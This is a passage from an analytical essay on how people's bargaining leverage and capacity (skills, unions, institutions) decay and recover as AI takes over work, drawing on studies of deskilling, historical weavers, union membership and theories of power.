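With $g = 1/30$, the profession stays at 15,000. If each engineer then trains only half as many newcomers, there are 12,697 engineers after ten years, close to the 12,874 in the simpler model. But the number keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off at 7,500, because fewer engineers train fewer successors. Ten years of data on the size of the profession would barely distinguish a decline that levels off from one that doesn't.

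### Structural and associational power

Sociologists draw a distinction close to the one between dependency ratio and stock. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, separated associational power, which workers build through unions, parties and works councils, from structural power, which they have simply because of their place in the economic system. Structural power roughly covers the positional and market power described earlier.

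Like the dependency ratio $d$, structural power can change as soon as an employer finds an alternative. Associational power behaves more like the stock $C$, since people have to build organisations and then maintain them. Wright did not make this comparison, and he offered no theory of how workers' power changes over time. The match is also inexact, because a scarce skill takes years to acquire and so belongs in the stock, but the bargaining power it brings in a tight labour market is structural.

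Wright noted that structural power can influence associational power, and his main argument suggests one way this might happen. He thought that employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganised and do worse as workers start to organise, but that beyond some threshold strong unions begin to help employers too. For example, unions can make workers more willing to accept new technology and help to run training that no single firm would pay for. Employers who benefit have less reason to fight unions. If they automated the work, they would no longer need the training or cooperation and might resist unions harder, so a fall in $d$ could speed up the erosion of $C$.

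### The capability trap

An organisation can look more productive while it runs down its own capacity. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain why so many firms fail to benefit from improvement programmes. They treated capability as a stock that grows with time spent on improvement and erodes as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Output depends on this capability and on the hours people spend on production. When managers move hours from improvement to production, output rises at once because capability hasn't yet fallen.

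In an imaginary tax office, each person works 40 hours a week, 32 on cases and 8 on upkeep, which means training and keeping procedures up to date. Capability starts at 1, and output is the hours spent on cases multiplied by capability. Eight hours of upkeep are enough to hold capability at 1, but with 4 hours it falls towards 0.5, with a time constant of five years. When managers cut upkeep to 4 hours, output jumps from 32 to 36. A year later it is 32.7, still above where it started. It drops below 32 after about 15 months and keeps falling towards 18.

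Repenning and Sterman call the early part of this process a "grace period". A trap follows, because lower capability leaves people further behind with their work, and they cut improvement again to catch up. Managers also tend to misread the cause. In one of the paper's examples, they press workers for more output and gain the equivalent of six hours per person per week. Two of those hours come from changes such as fewer breaks, and four come from skipping training and improvement. The managers conclude that people had been slacking, and overestimate the effect of pressure by a factor of three. When performance falls months or years later, they apply more pressure.

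*The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference paper, applies the idea beyond manufacturing to the American health care system and a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis. This makes it plausible that the idea also applies to public bodies such as the tax office, although the office's numbers are only illustrative.

AI could make the grace period much longer. In an ordinary capability trap, output eventually falls and managers learn that something is wrong. But if an AI system takes over the cases that staff can no longer handle, output may never fall. The office would discover which skills it had lost only if it tried to work without the system, and until it rebuilt them, it could not credibly threaten the supplier that it would stop using the system.

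The drain can also begin before AI does any of the work, through a loop of falling investment in skills that Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. People neglect training because they expect lower returns from it in future, whereas in the capability trap they neglect it because of today's workload. In the equation for capacity, the inflow $I$ falls while $d$ is still high.

In *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989), a reply to Dierickx and Cool, Barney pointed out that one can compare the cost of accumulating a stock with the value of what it makes possible. A student who faces four years of training for a career that may last five years, rather than thirty, has good reason to choose something else. Even a wrong forecast can reduce the stock. If the intake of engineers halves because students expect automation within a decade, and the automation never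 comes, the country will end the decade with 12,874 engineers instead of 15,000.

### Rights and the thin veneer

Institutions may be the longest-lasting part of the stock. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built universal schooling and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, they write, autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped to bring democracy two generations later. If so, today's rights are partly a product of states' past dependence on their citizens, and people may be able to use those rights after that dependence has declined.

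Leicht's *AI & Jobs*, an essay on what would happen to people if AI did nearly all human work, discusses whether they could. He calls the most pessimistic answer the "thin veneer" view. On this view, democracy, welfare and charity merely cover a system of hard leverage, and exist because people could otherwise strike, stop buying things or revolt. Once governments and owners of capital no longer need workers, they have no reason to spend anything on people. Spending power would not help people who lived on welfare, since a government that withheld the payments could leave the money with taxpayers, who would spend it instead. Giving everybody a share of the world's computing power would not help either, because those who held real power could take it back.

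The opposite view, which Leicht calls "deep utopia", is that people want to look after each other and will do so generously once there is enough to go around. He attributes it to Mechanize, a company that advocates automating all jobs. Supporters of this view can point out that redistribution has grown over the past few centuries. Leicht concedes that it kept growing even when armies became smaller and more technological, which should have reduced ordinary people's leverage. Supporters also expect AI to make a good life very cheap to provide. Leicht doubts this, partly because the goods that make up a normal life change as societies get richer, so that nobody now sells a medieval peasant's way of life, even though it might cost very little.

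Leicht's own view, which he calls a "thick veneer", is that institutions will keep working for some time after full automation, out of inertia and because people still hold the values they grew up with. But he thinks those values depend on most people having jobs and facing similar risks. The few who still mattered to the economy would gradually lose their sense of kinship with everyone else and start to ask why they should pay for the rest. People would by then have lost the leverage they needed to restore the institutions.

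Leicht doesn't use equations, but we can translate these views into assumptions about a stock of institutions. On the thin veneer view, $\tau$ is close to zero, so institutions collapse almost as soon as dependence does, and a modeller could simply use $d$ alone. On the utopian view, the inflow that maintains institutions comes from goodwill and doesn't depend on leverage. On Leicht's view, $\tau$ is long but the inflow depends on leverage, so institutions persist for a while after leverage is lost and then decay.

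Leicht's main evidence that goodwill is not enough is the American government's cuts to its foreign aid agency, USAID. The agency cost little compared with the size of the economy, and the people who lost its aid had almost no leverage over American voters, so the case suggests that a low cost does not protect spending from cuts. However, the United States had kept up the aid for decades, which is hard to explain if institutions without leverage behind them collapse at once. One case also cannot show how long a country's own welfare state would last, especially since its citizens could presumably still vote.

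### Skilled people whom nobody needs

The handloom weavers of industrial Britain are a problem for the stock view, because their wages fell even as their numbers grew. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the cotton industry had 184,000 handloom weavers in 1806, earning about 240 old pence (one pound) a week. By 1820 it had 240,000, earning 99 pence. They could still weave as well as ever, and they could act together to some extent. According to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, over 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage in 1807, but the House of Commons rejected it.

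Machines cannot explain all of the weavers' loss of pay before 1820. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so newcomers kept arriving. Workers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, and less than 10% of men could vote. On a broad definition of capacity, the weavers had plenty of skilled people but few institutions, so their loss of pay doesn't show that having both would have been useless.

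By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. The number of handloom weavers held at around 250,000, but their weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s and concludes that the power loom "devalued the old skills". He also argues that the weavers' earlier prosperity helped to cause this, because their skill was so scarce and well paid around 1800 that even a poor machine was worth developing. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, wove at about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could compete partly because factories ran it for longer hours and paid the women who operated it less.

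Dierickx and Cool recognised the same danger for firms. Xerox had an extensive network of technicians to repair its photocopiers, which competitors would have found hard to copy. Canon designed machines that needed less service instead of trying to copy the network, so customers had less use for Xerox's technicians even though Xerox still had them.

A stock therefore cannot be leverage by itself. Even perfectly organised weavers would have come up against the ceiling that the dependency ratio sets.

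Capacity can also be useful even to people whom nobody needs. If they can grow their own food or run their own workshops, they can support themselves when an employer offers too little. In the earlier bargaining example, this raises $u$, what the workers can get elsewhere. Many weavers lacked such an alternative. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that returning to farming was hard for them, partly because landowners had enclosed much of the common land.

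### One stock or several

A single number for capacity also hides differences among the things it adds up. The historian Tirthankar Roy argues that Indian handloom weaving combined various skills, including design, and that competition from machines widened the inequality among weavers instead of ruining them all equally. A model that counted weavers would not distinguish those who could produce distinctive designs from those who wove plain cloth.

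Skills, organisation and law differ from each other even more. A parliament can quickly repeal nurses' right to strike, but the nurses keep their skills. A union can dissolve while its members keep both their skills and their rights. If a modeller scored each of the three from 0 to 1 and took the average, a fully skilled workforce with full legal rights but no organisation would score 0.67, even though it couldn't coordinate a strike.

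Worker organisation can vary widely within one country. In the United States in 2025, 34.3% of public-sector workers belonged to unions, compared with 5.9% of private-sector workers (The Hamilton Project, 2026), so a national average would describe neither group well.

Dierickx and Cool's framework can accommodate several stocks. They observed that how fast a firm builds one asset often depends on how much of another it already has. For example, a company without a service network hears fewer suggestions from customers, which makes it harder to develop new products. Workers with strong legal protection can likewise recruit for a union at less risk, and a strong union can campaign for better laws. In equations, each stock's inflow would depend on the levels of the others. The loss of one could then slowly drain the rest, even if nothing damaged them directly.

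This version is more realistic but harder to fit to data. A modeller would need to estimate a separate inflow and time constant for each stock, as well as how strongly the stocks support each other.

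## How fast human capacity drains and how fast it is rebuilt

If professionals lose a skill with a time constant of six months, any leverage that depends on it will fall soon after AI takes over the work. If the time constant is thirty years, much of that leverage could last for decades.

Studies of skill loss rarely report time constants, but a comparison of before and after is enough for a rough one. If nothing flows in and a fraction $r$ of the stock is left after a time $t$, then

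$$\tau = -\frac{t}{\ln r}$$

A skill that drops to 80% of its old level in a year has a time constant of about four and a half years, assuming it would eventually fall to zero. If it would level off above zero, the true time constant is shorter. The time constants below are new calculations from published figures, and the researchers who collected those figures are not responsible for them.

### Skills without practice

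Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled the results of 53 articles on people who had learned something and then stopped practising. People lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year the loss averaged 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was then doing worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones.

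These results show that skill drains, but they don't give a time constant. A loss in standard deviations is measured against the variation between people, whereas $r$ is a share of the original skill. Many of the studies also used tasks people had only just learned, and a surgeon with twenty years' experience may forget more slowly.

Forgotten skills are usually quicker to learn the second time. Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Über das Gedächtnis* (*On Memory*), memorised lists of meaningless syllables and timed himself as he relearned them. After a month he could recite almost nothing, yet he still needed about a fifth less time than at first. Memorising syllables is very different from using professional skills, but the result suggests that a test of current performance can underestimate what people have kept.

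Evidence from people who use automation at work is harder to convert into a rate of skill loss. *The enrichment paradox* cites research by Casner and Schooler in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, although their manual flying had held up well. The model in *The enrichment paradox* treats this as a 38% loss of skill, but the share of pilots who fail also depends on how far above the pass mark they started. The paper also cites a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of satellite navigation and the change in their spatial memory over three years. This suggests that heavier users lost more, but it doesn't show how much anyone lost.

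### Endoscopists who got used to AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors partly by how often they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help spot adenomas. They compared examinations that doctors did without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

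The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The drop was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and his colleagues were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could produce that pattern, since a centre that has three unusually good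 months tends to do worse in the next three.

If the drop was real, it was fast, because the second period began when the AI arrived and the doctors had been exposed to it for only about six weeks on average. If the decline was exponential, an average drop of 21% over the first three months implies a time constant of about six months. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to time constants of about three months and two years.

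The experts may have started to look less carefully because they expected the software to point things out. The researchers described it as "a genuine change in behavior". Experts who still examined patients every week are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like that quickly. A habit of looking less carefully might also disappear quickly, in which case the time constant would be a poor guide to how long deeper expertise lasts.

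A Norwegian trial points that way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 100 colonoscopies each before they had AI, a similar number while they used it and more after they gave it up. Mori was also one of the researchers on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a cruder measure than adenomas because it relies on doctors to judge the size by eye:

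| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while they used AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss in either group. They suggest the Polish result may be a temporary effect, since Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

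The trial is too small to rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. The less experienced doctors had also gained up to two years' practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. Okumura and colleagues, whose study the Norwegian researchers discuss, likewise found that unaided detection rates did not decline over three years after an AI system arrived, but their doctors also had time to improve for other reasons.

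The colonoscopy studies leave open whether experienced doctors lose some unaided performance within months and regain it within months of giving up AI, or lose nothing. Either way, the studies give little support to a model in which experts who keep practising lose their skill permanently.

### Skills that people never acquire

Trainees who use AI from the start may never develop a skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators call this "never-skilling". It reduces the inflow to the stock of human capacity, whereas forgetting increases the outflow.

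Some research that people cite as evidence of skill loss is about the inflow of new skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, some had a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some had only their books.

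Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with the hints version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so the students had hardly had time to forget anything, and those with the ordinary chatbot did worse because they had learned less. *The enrichment paradox* nevertheless uses the 17% to estimate how fast people forget.

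*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students did poorly on the exam because they had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers tested the chatbot with that question, it was right only about half the time, but its mistakes didn't seem to explain the poor exam results. The students did not think they had learned less, so they had no obvious reason to change how they worked.

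*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15% of the total.) The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need to check an AI system's work.

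Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on what people asked the assistant to do. Those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while those who let it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups had seven and four members, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. The session took about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin point out that real skills take months or years to form.

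Other experiments have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of them. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Liu and colleagues found in trials with 1,222 people that AI help harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who asked for solutions. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later.

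Observational studies cover more people over longer periods, but they can't separate the effect of AI from the habits of people who rely on it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for major contests. Students who already want to get better may be the ones who use AI to learn.

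Fan concludes that none of this shows how AI is affecting skills across a whole population. Researchers with data on millions of users can see how people use AI but not what they can do without it, and those who test unaided skill usually have at most about a thousand participants.

Even a large effect on learners would take a long time to show in the workforce. The structural engineers from the capacity equation work for 30 years on average. If every new engineer arrived with 17% less skill than before, the profession's total skill would eventually fall by 17%, but it would fall by less than 5% in the first ten years.

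Never-skilling is also harder to reverse than forgetting. A doctor who has become careless may recover by working without AI for a while, but one who never learned needs full training. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of trainees in which the threshold for adequate detection was 325 colonoscopies for male patients and 539 for female patients. A trainee who did 100 a year would need more than three years of skilled supervision to reach even the lower number.

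If forgetting and retirement drain the same stock, their rates add. With invented time constants of 5 years for forgetting and 30 for retirement, the stock loses $1/5 + 1/30$, or about 23%, of its level per year, a combined time constant of 4.3 years. The faster process dominates, so a modeller who has to choose one time constant for skills should first decide whether the people who have them will keep practising.

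### Shipyards, airliners and submarines

Organisations can also lose what they have learned, even while their members stay competent. During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, nearly identical cargo vessels, and the labour needed for each ship fell steeply as the yards gained experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimates that the yards lost about 25% of their accumulated experience each month, a time constant of about three and a half months. At that rate, only about 3% would be left after a year without production.

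That estimate now looks too fast. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-analysed the programme and found a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month, which gives a time constant of 16 to 25 months. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) found a similar figure for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. After Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, each plane took more labour to build than before, which shouldn't happen if a firm never forgets. Benkard estimated that about 61% of the company's experience survived from one year to the next, a time constant of about two years.

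All three studies inferred this experience from how much labour each ship or plane took, so changes in the design or in the quality of recruits could look like forgetting if the researchers did not fully allow for them.

Losing 39% of experience in a year can also reduce the ability to produce by less than 39%. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per plane by 20%, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing. A firm that has lost 39% of its experience then needs about 17% more labour per plane. The time constant is about two years for experience but about six for output per hour. A modeller has to decide whether $C$ stands for experience or output per hour before using Benkard's number.

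These estimates describe loss. The best-documented case of the time and cost of rebuilding may be Britain's Astute submarines, described in RAND's *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (Schank et al., 2011). Britain had little new submarine design work for years after designing the previous class, the Vanguard, and its yard at Barrow-in-Furness lost many experienced designers and engineers. The government ordered the first three Astute boats in 1997. The first was due to enter service in 2005, but the navy commissioned it in 2010.

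By 2003 the programme was in such trouble that the government agreed to pay about £430 million more, and the contractor, BAE Systems, took on another £250 million. BAE also brought in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines. The gap in design work was one cause of the trouble, but the Ministry of Defence had also handed more responsibility to the contractor while cutting its own technical staff, and the designers were struggling with new software. Rebuilding a lost skill therefore accounts for only part of the five-year delay and the extra money.

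Even so, Britain had money, a strong motive and an ally with the missing expertise. A country that lets AI design its submarines might find no such ally if other countries have done the same.

### Unions

Union membership is the easiest aspect of collective organisation to count. It is only a rough guide to the ability to strike, which also depends on money, law and members' willingness to take part.

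Union membership has often declined slowly. About 24% of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in 1973 and 5.9% in 2025, which gives a time constant of about 37 years. This share also fell when non-union firms grew, but the number of British union members declined at about the same rate, from 13.2 million in 1979 to about 7.8 million in 1998, a time constant of about 36 years.

A change in the law can make the decline much faster. New Zealand's Employment Contracts Act of 1991 abolished the national wage awards that had supported unions. Union membership fell from about 600,000 when the Act came into force to about 300,000 in 1999, which gives a time constant of about 12 years. Some of those who left had probably joined only because their job required it, so the unions may have lost a smaller share of their fighting strength than of their members. In 2000 a new government passed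 a law more favourable to unions. Membership recovered a little over the following decade but stayed far below its old level.

The American air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, collapsed within weeks. About 13,000 controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981, which was illegal for federal employees. Two days later President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 who had refused to return, and in October the authorities withdrew the union's right to represent controllers. Their successors had no certified union until 1987. The government also took years to replace the dismissed controllers, and at the end of the decade it still had fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

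Yet unions have sometimes grown much faster than they declined. American unions lost about two million of their five million members between 1920 and 1933. They had regained them all by 1937, after a new law protected the right to organise and workers occupied car plants in Flint, Michigan. The United Auto Workers is usually said to have grown from about 30,000 members to 500,000 within a year of that strike. In Poland, the independent union Solidarity gained nearly ten million members in little more than a year after it was founded in 1980.

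Solidarity also shows how badly a membership count can mislead. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and then banned the union, so its legal membership dropped to zero, but activists kept an underground network going. When the government legalised Solidarity again in April 1989, far fewer people joined than in 1980, yet two months later its candidates won nearly every seat they were allowed to contest. A model that tracked only members would have missed most of the capacity that survived the ban and overestimated how much the union needed to rebuild.

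### Loss and rebuilding compared

The table puts these estimates side by side. The loss column gives time constants unless it says otherwise.

| Capacity | Time to lose | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists' unaided detection (Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues) | About 6 months (range 3 months to 2 years), if there is a loss | Perhaps a few months without AI |
| Skills after people stop practising (Arthur and colleagues) | Large loss after more than a year; no time constant | Not measured; usually faster than first learning |
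| Skills that new entrants never learn | About 30 years, as trained people retire (assumed career length) | Full training, often several years |
| Shipbuilding experience (Thompson) | 16 to 25 months | No estimate |
| Aircraft-building experience (Benkard) | About 2 years | No estimate |
| Submarine design (Schank and colleagues) | No estimate | First boat 5 years late, partly for other reasons |
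| American private-sector union share, 1973–2025 | About 37 years | No recovery so far |
| New Zealand union membership, 1991–1999 | About 12 years | No full recovery |
| American union membership, 1920–1933 | About 24 years | 4 years to regain the 1920 level |
| American air traffic controllers' union, 1981 | 11 weeks from strike to loss of recognition | Nearly 6 years to a new union |

Rebuilding is sometimes faster than loss. American unions in the 1930s regained in four years what they had lost in thirteen, although rebuilding took much longer than loss for the controllers and probably for the submarine designers. These cases may not be typical, because dramatic failures attract more attention than skills that quietly came back. Nobody seems to have used the same method to measure both the loss and the recovery of a capacity in a profession that AI had largely replaced.

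In the simplest capacity equation, if the inflow falls and then returns to its old level, the stock recovers with the same time constant with which it declined. Rebuilding takes longer if the inflow does not return, for example because the people who could have trained newcomers have left or because the law has changed. It can be faster if the inflow rises far above its old level, as it did in Flint. A modeller who wants recovery to be slower than decline therefore has to specify what holds the inflow down, because a longer time constant would slow both.

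Capacity is only one part of leverage, so none of these figures is a time constant for leverage. Most members of PATCO, the air traffic controllers' union, went on strike together, and their jobs took years to learn. But within days the government was running more than half the scheduled flights with supervisors, military controllers and people who had stayed at work. The strikers lost because the government could do without them for longer than they had expected.

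## Leverage as a flow of influence

Air traffic controllers pressed the government hardest in August 1981, when most of them went on strike, but they turned out to have little leverage. A measure of leverage based on what people do each year would have peaked just before their union collapsed.

"A flow of influence" can mean exercised influence ($F$), the influence that people use in a year by striking, voting, refusing orders and spending money. It can also mean the speed at which decisions pass from people to AI, which the phrase "gradual disempowerment" brings to mind.

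### The speed of the handover

In a hypothetical ministry, officials at first make all 1,000 kinds of decision, then hand over 100 kinds a year to an AI system until none are left. The kinds they still make are a stock, and the handover is its outflow.

The outflow is zero both before the handover starts and after it is complete, so a model that called it leverage would give officials the same score when they made every decision and when they made none. During the handover, a higher score would mean that they were losing control faster. The outflow is still worth measuring because it shows how much time is left. If 600 kinds of decision remain and 100 leave each year, the officials have six years. But the outflow is a rate of loss, so a modeller still has to define what people are losing.

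### The union that never strikes

Exercised influence is a more serious candidate, but it doesn't easily account for a union so strong that employers always concede, because such a union has a lot of leverage but never has to strike.

The economist John Hicks explained in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) why this case should be common. An employer facing a wage demand compares the cost of paying with the cost of a strike, so it will pay more to avoid a strike it expects to be longer. Workers compare the hardship of a strike with the wage on offer, so they will hold out for less time if the offer is better. Hicks drew these as two curves, which cross at the highest wage that skilful negotiators can get.

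In an invented example, a pay agreement covers 50 weeks and a strike costs the employer £250 per worker per week. The employer will therefore add up to £5 to weekly pay for each week of strike it expects to avoid. The workers would strike for 12 weeks rather than accept no rise, and for one week less for every £5 offered. The curves cross at a rise of £30, for which the workers would strike for six weeks. If the union asks for £30, the employer agrees without a strike. If it asks for £40, the employer refuses, because the workers would strike for only four weeks to get that much, and avoiding a four-week strike is worth only £20 a week to the employer.

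If the employer then installs robots that halve the cost of a strike, the curves cross at £20 instead of £30, and the union loses a third of what it could win. If both sides know this, there are no strike days before or after the change. If the union hasn't noticed the change and still insists on £30, a strike begins, so the fall in leverage has increased exercised influence.

Hicks concluded that most strikes result from faulty negotiation, usually because the two sides disagree about how long the workers can hold out. He also thought that, within wide limits, more peaceful unions have more influence on wages. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes a more general argument by the economist John Kennan. If a theory could predict a strike and its outcome, the two sides could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the cost of striking.

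*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, by Fernandez and Glazer, presents a model in which strikes don't require a mistake. The union decides in each period whether to strike, and it may strike for several periods before the two sides settle, even though both are rational and know everything relevant. This weakens Hicks's explanation of strikes, but it doesn't make strike days a better measure of leverage. The same two parties could also settle at once, so their bargaining strength alone doesn't determine how many days they lose.

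### Having power and exercising it

It is a mistake to treat power as nothing more than its use. Peter Morriss called this the "exercise fallacy", and Steven Lukes later conceded that his original definition in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) had confused power with its use. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that people can refrain from doing something only if they were able to do it, so a union that chooses not to strike must be able to strike.

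Philosophers of science met a similar problem with words such as "soluble". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule, which Carnap accepted, that defines the word only for things that someone has put into water. The rule leaves open whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. A definition based on strike days does worse, because a union that has never struck scores zero.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. His measure does not count how often A uses that power. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

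Dahl's measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it has no unit of time and is not a flow. To turn it into one, we would have to multiply it by the number of attempts per year. If each demand a union makes raises the chance of a concession by 0.6, one demand a year brings an average of 0.6 extra concessions a year and five bring three, though the union's power by Dahl's measure is the same in both cases.

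A flow measure that counted threats as well as strikes would still miss the influence of people who get their way without threatening anyone. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. He is more powerful than a mafioso who has to plead and bribe. An employer who raises pay every January to keep the union quiet is in much the same position as the henchmen.

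Another fix is to count what people get, such as pay rises per year, whether or not they did anything to get it. This would give a high score to the union that never strikes but also, as Abizadeh's opponents would point out, to people who are merely lucky. Brian Barry distinguished people who do well by exercising power from those who passively benefit from what others do, and Keith Dowding calls the second group's advantage "systematic luck". For example, the employer might be raising pay every January only because rival firms are doing so.

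Abizadeh's own test for power, whether an outcome would come about if the person wanted it, helps here. Suppose the workers had wanted shorter hours instead of more money. An employer who feared a strike would probably have cut hours, while one who was only matching its rivals would have gone on offering money. But to apply the test, a researcher has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose. Dependency ratios have the same drawback, and the main reason to measure a flow was to avoid it.

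Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy" of reducing power to the resources behind it. This looks like a problem for anyone who equates leverage with the stock of capacity, although Dowding (2008) replies that the reduction need not be a fallacy if one measures the resources correctly. The example of the handloom weavers supports Morriss, since they kept their skills while their pay collapsed.

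### What strike statistics show

Strike statistics contain some information about leverage. *Strikes and Wages* (1990) and Cramton and Tracy (1992) both found that strikes are more likely when unemployment is lower. Workers are harder to replace when few people are looking for jobs, so strikes seem to be more common when workers are in a stronger position.

Edgar Hardcastle, a socialist writing in 1972, reported that Britain lost 2.4 million working days to strikes in 1966 and 13.6 million in 1971, with some 20 million likely in 1972. Trade was slack and unemployment had at one point passed a million. He thought employers were resisting harder because a stoppage costs them less when they can't sell much anyway. If he was right, strike days rose partly because workers had less leverage.

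Strikes also don't reliably go with better or worse pay. *Strikes and Wages* tested a theory in which strikes reveal how much a firm can afford to pay, so wages should vary with whether workers struck and for how long. It found no systematic relation between strikes and wages.

Official counts also leave out disputes that never become strikes. Cramton and Tracy note that American unions often let a contract expire and keep working under its terms while they negotiate. Workers in such a "holdout" put some pressure on the employer but lose no working days.

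Automation might raise or lower the number of strikes. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) argue that higher strike costs need not mean fewer strikes, so a modeller can't assume that strikes would become either more or less frequent if automation made them cheaper for employers.

W. H. Hutt, an opponent of unions who blamed them for lowering incomes, also argued in *The Strike-Threat System* that fear of strikes does far more economic damage than strikes themselves. In a thought experiment quoted on an LSE blog, the economist Paul Samuelson asked why an employer would pay 3 dollars an hour if it could get workers for 2 and their union could never strike. The extra dollar would come from a right to strike that the workers might not use for years.

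### The case for counting what people do

The best argument for $F$ is that much of it is already recorded. Governments publish figures for votes cast, consumer spending and days lost to strikes, but there are no such figures for what would happen if everyone stopped work.

Records of action can still overstate influence. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954 because there was no systematic record of what senators had done before each vote. Dahl saw what he called the problem of the chameleon, that a senator who always guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank first without influencing anyone. An official who approved whatever an AI system recommended would score just as well on a count of decisions that matched his vote.

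Measuring leverage by the influence people exercise also works better for voting and spending than for strikes. A strike happens when a threat has failed to win a concession, but customers normally affect what firms make by buying things, and a party needs people to vote, not just to have the right to. Even so, the amount people spend may be less informative than their share of total spending. If people spend $15 trillion a year out of a total of $20 trillion, and machines then add $80 trillion, people's share falls from 75% to 15% even though they spend as much as before.

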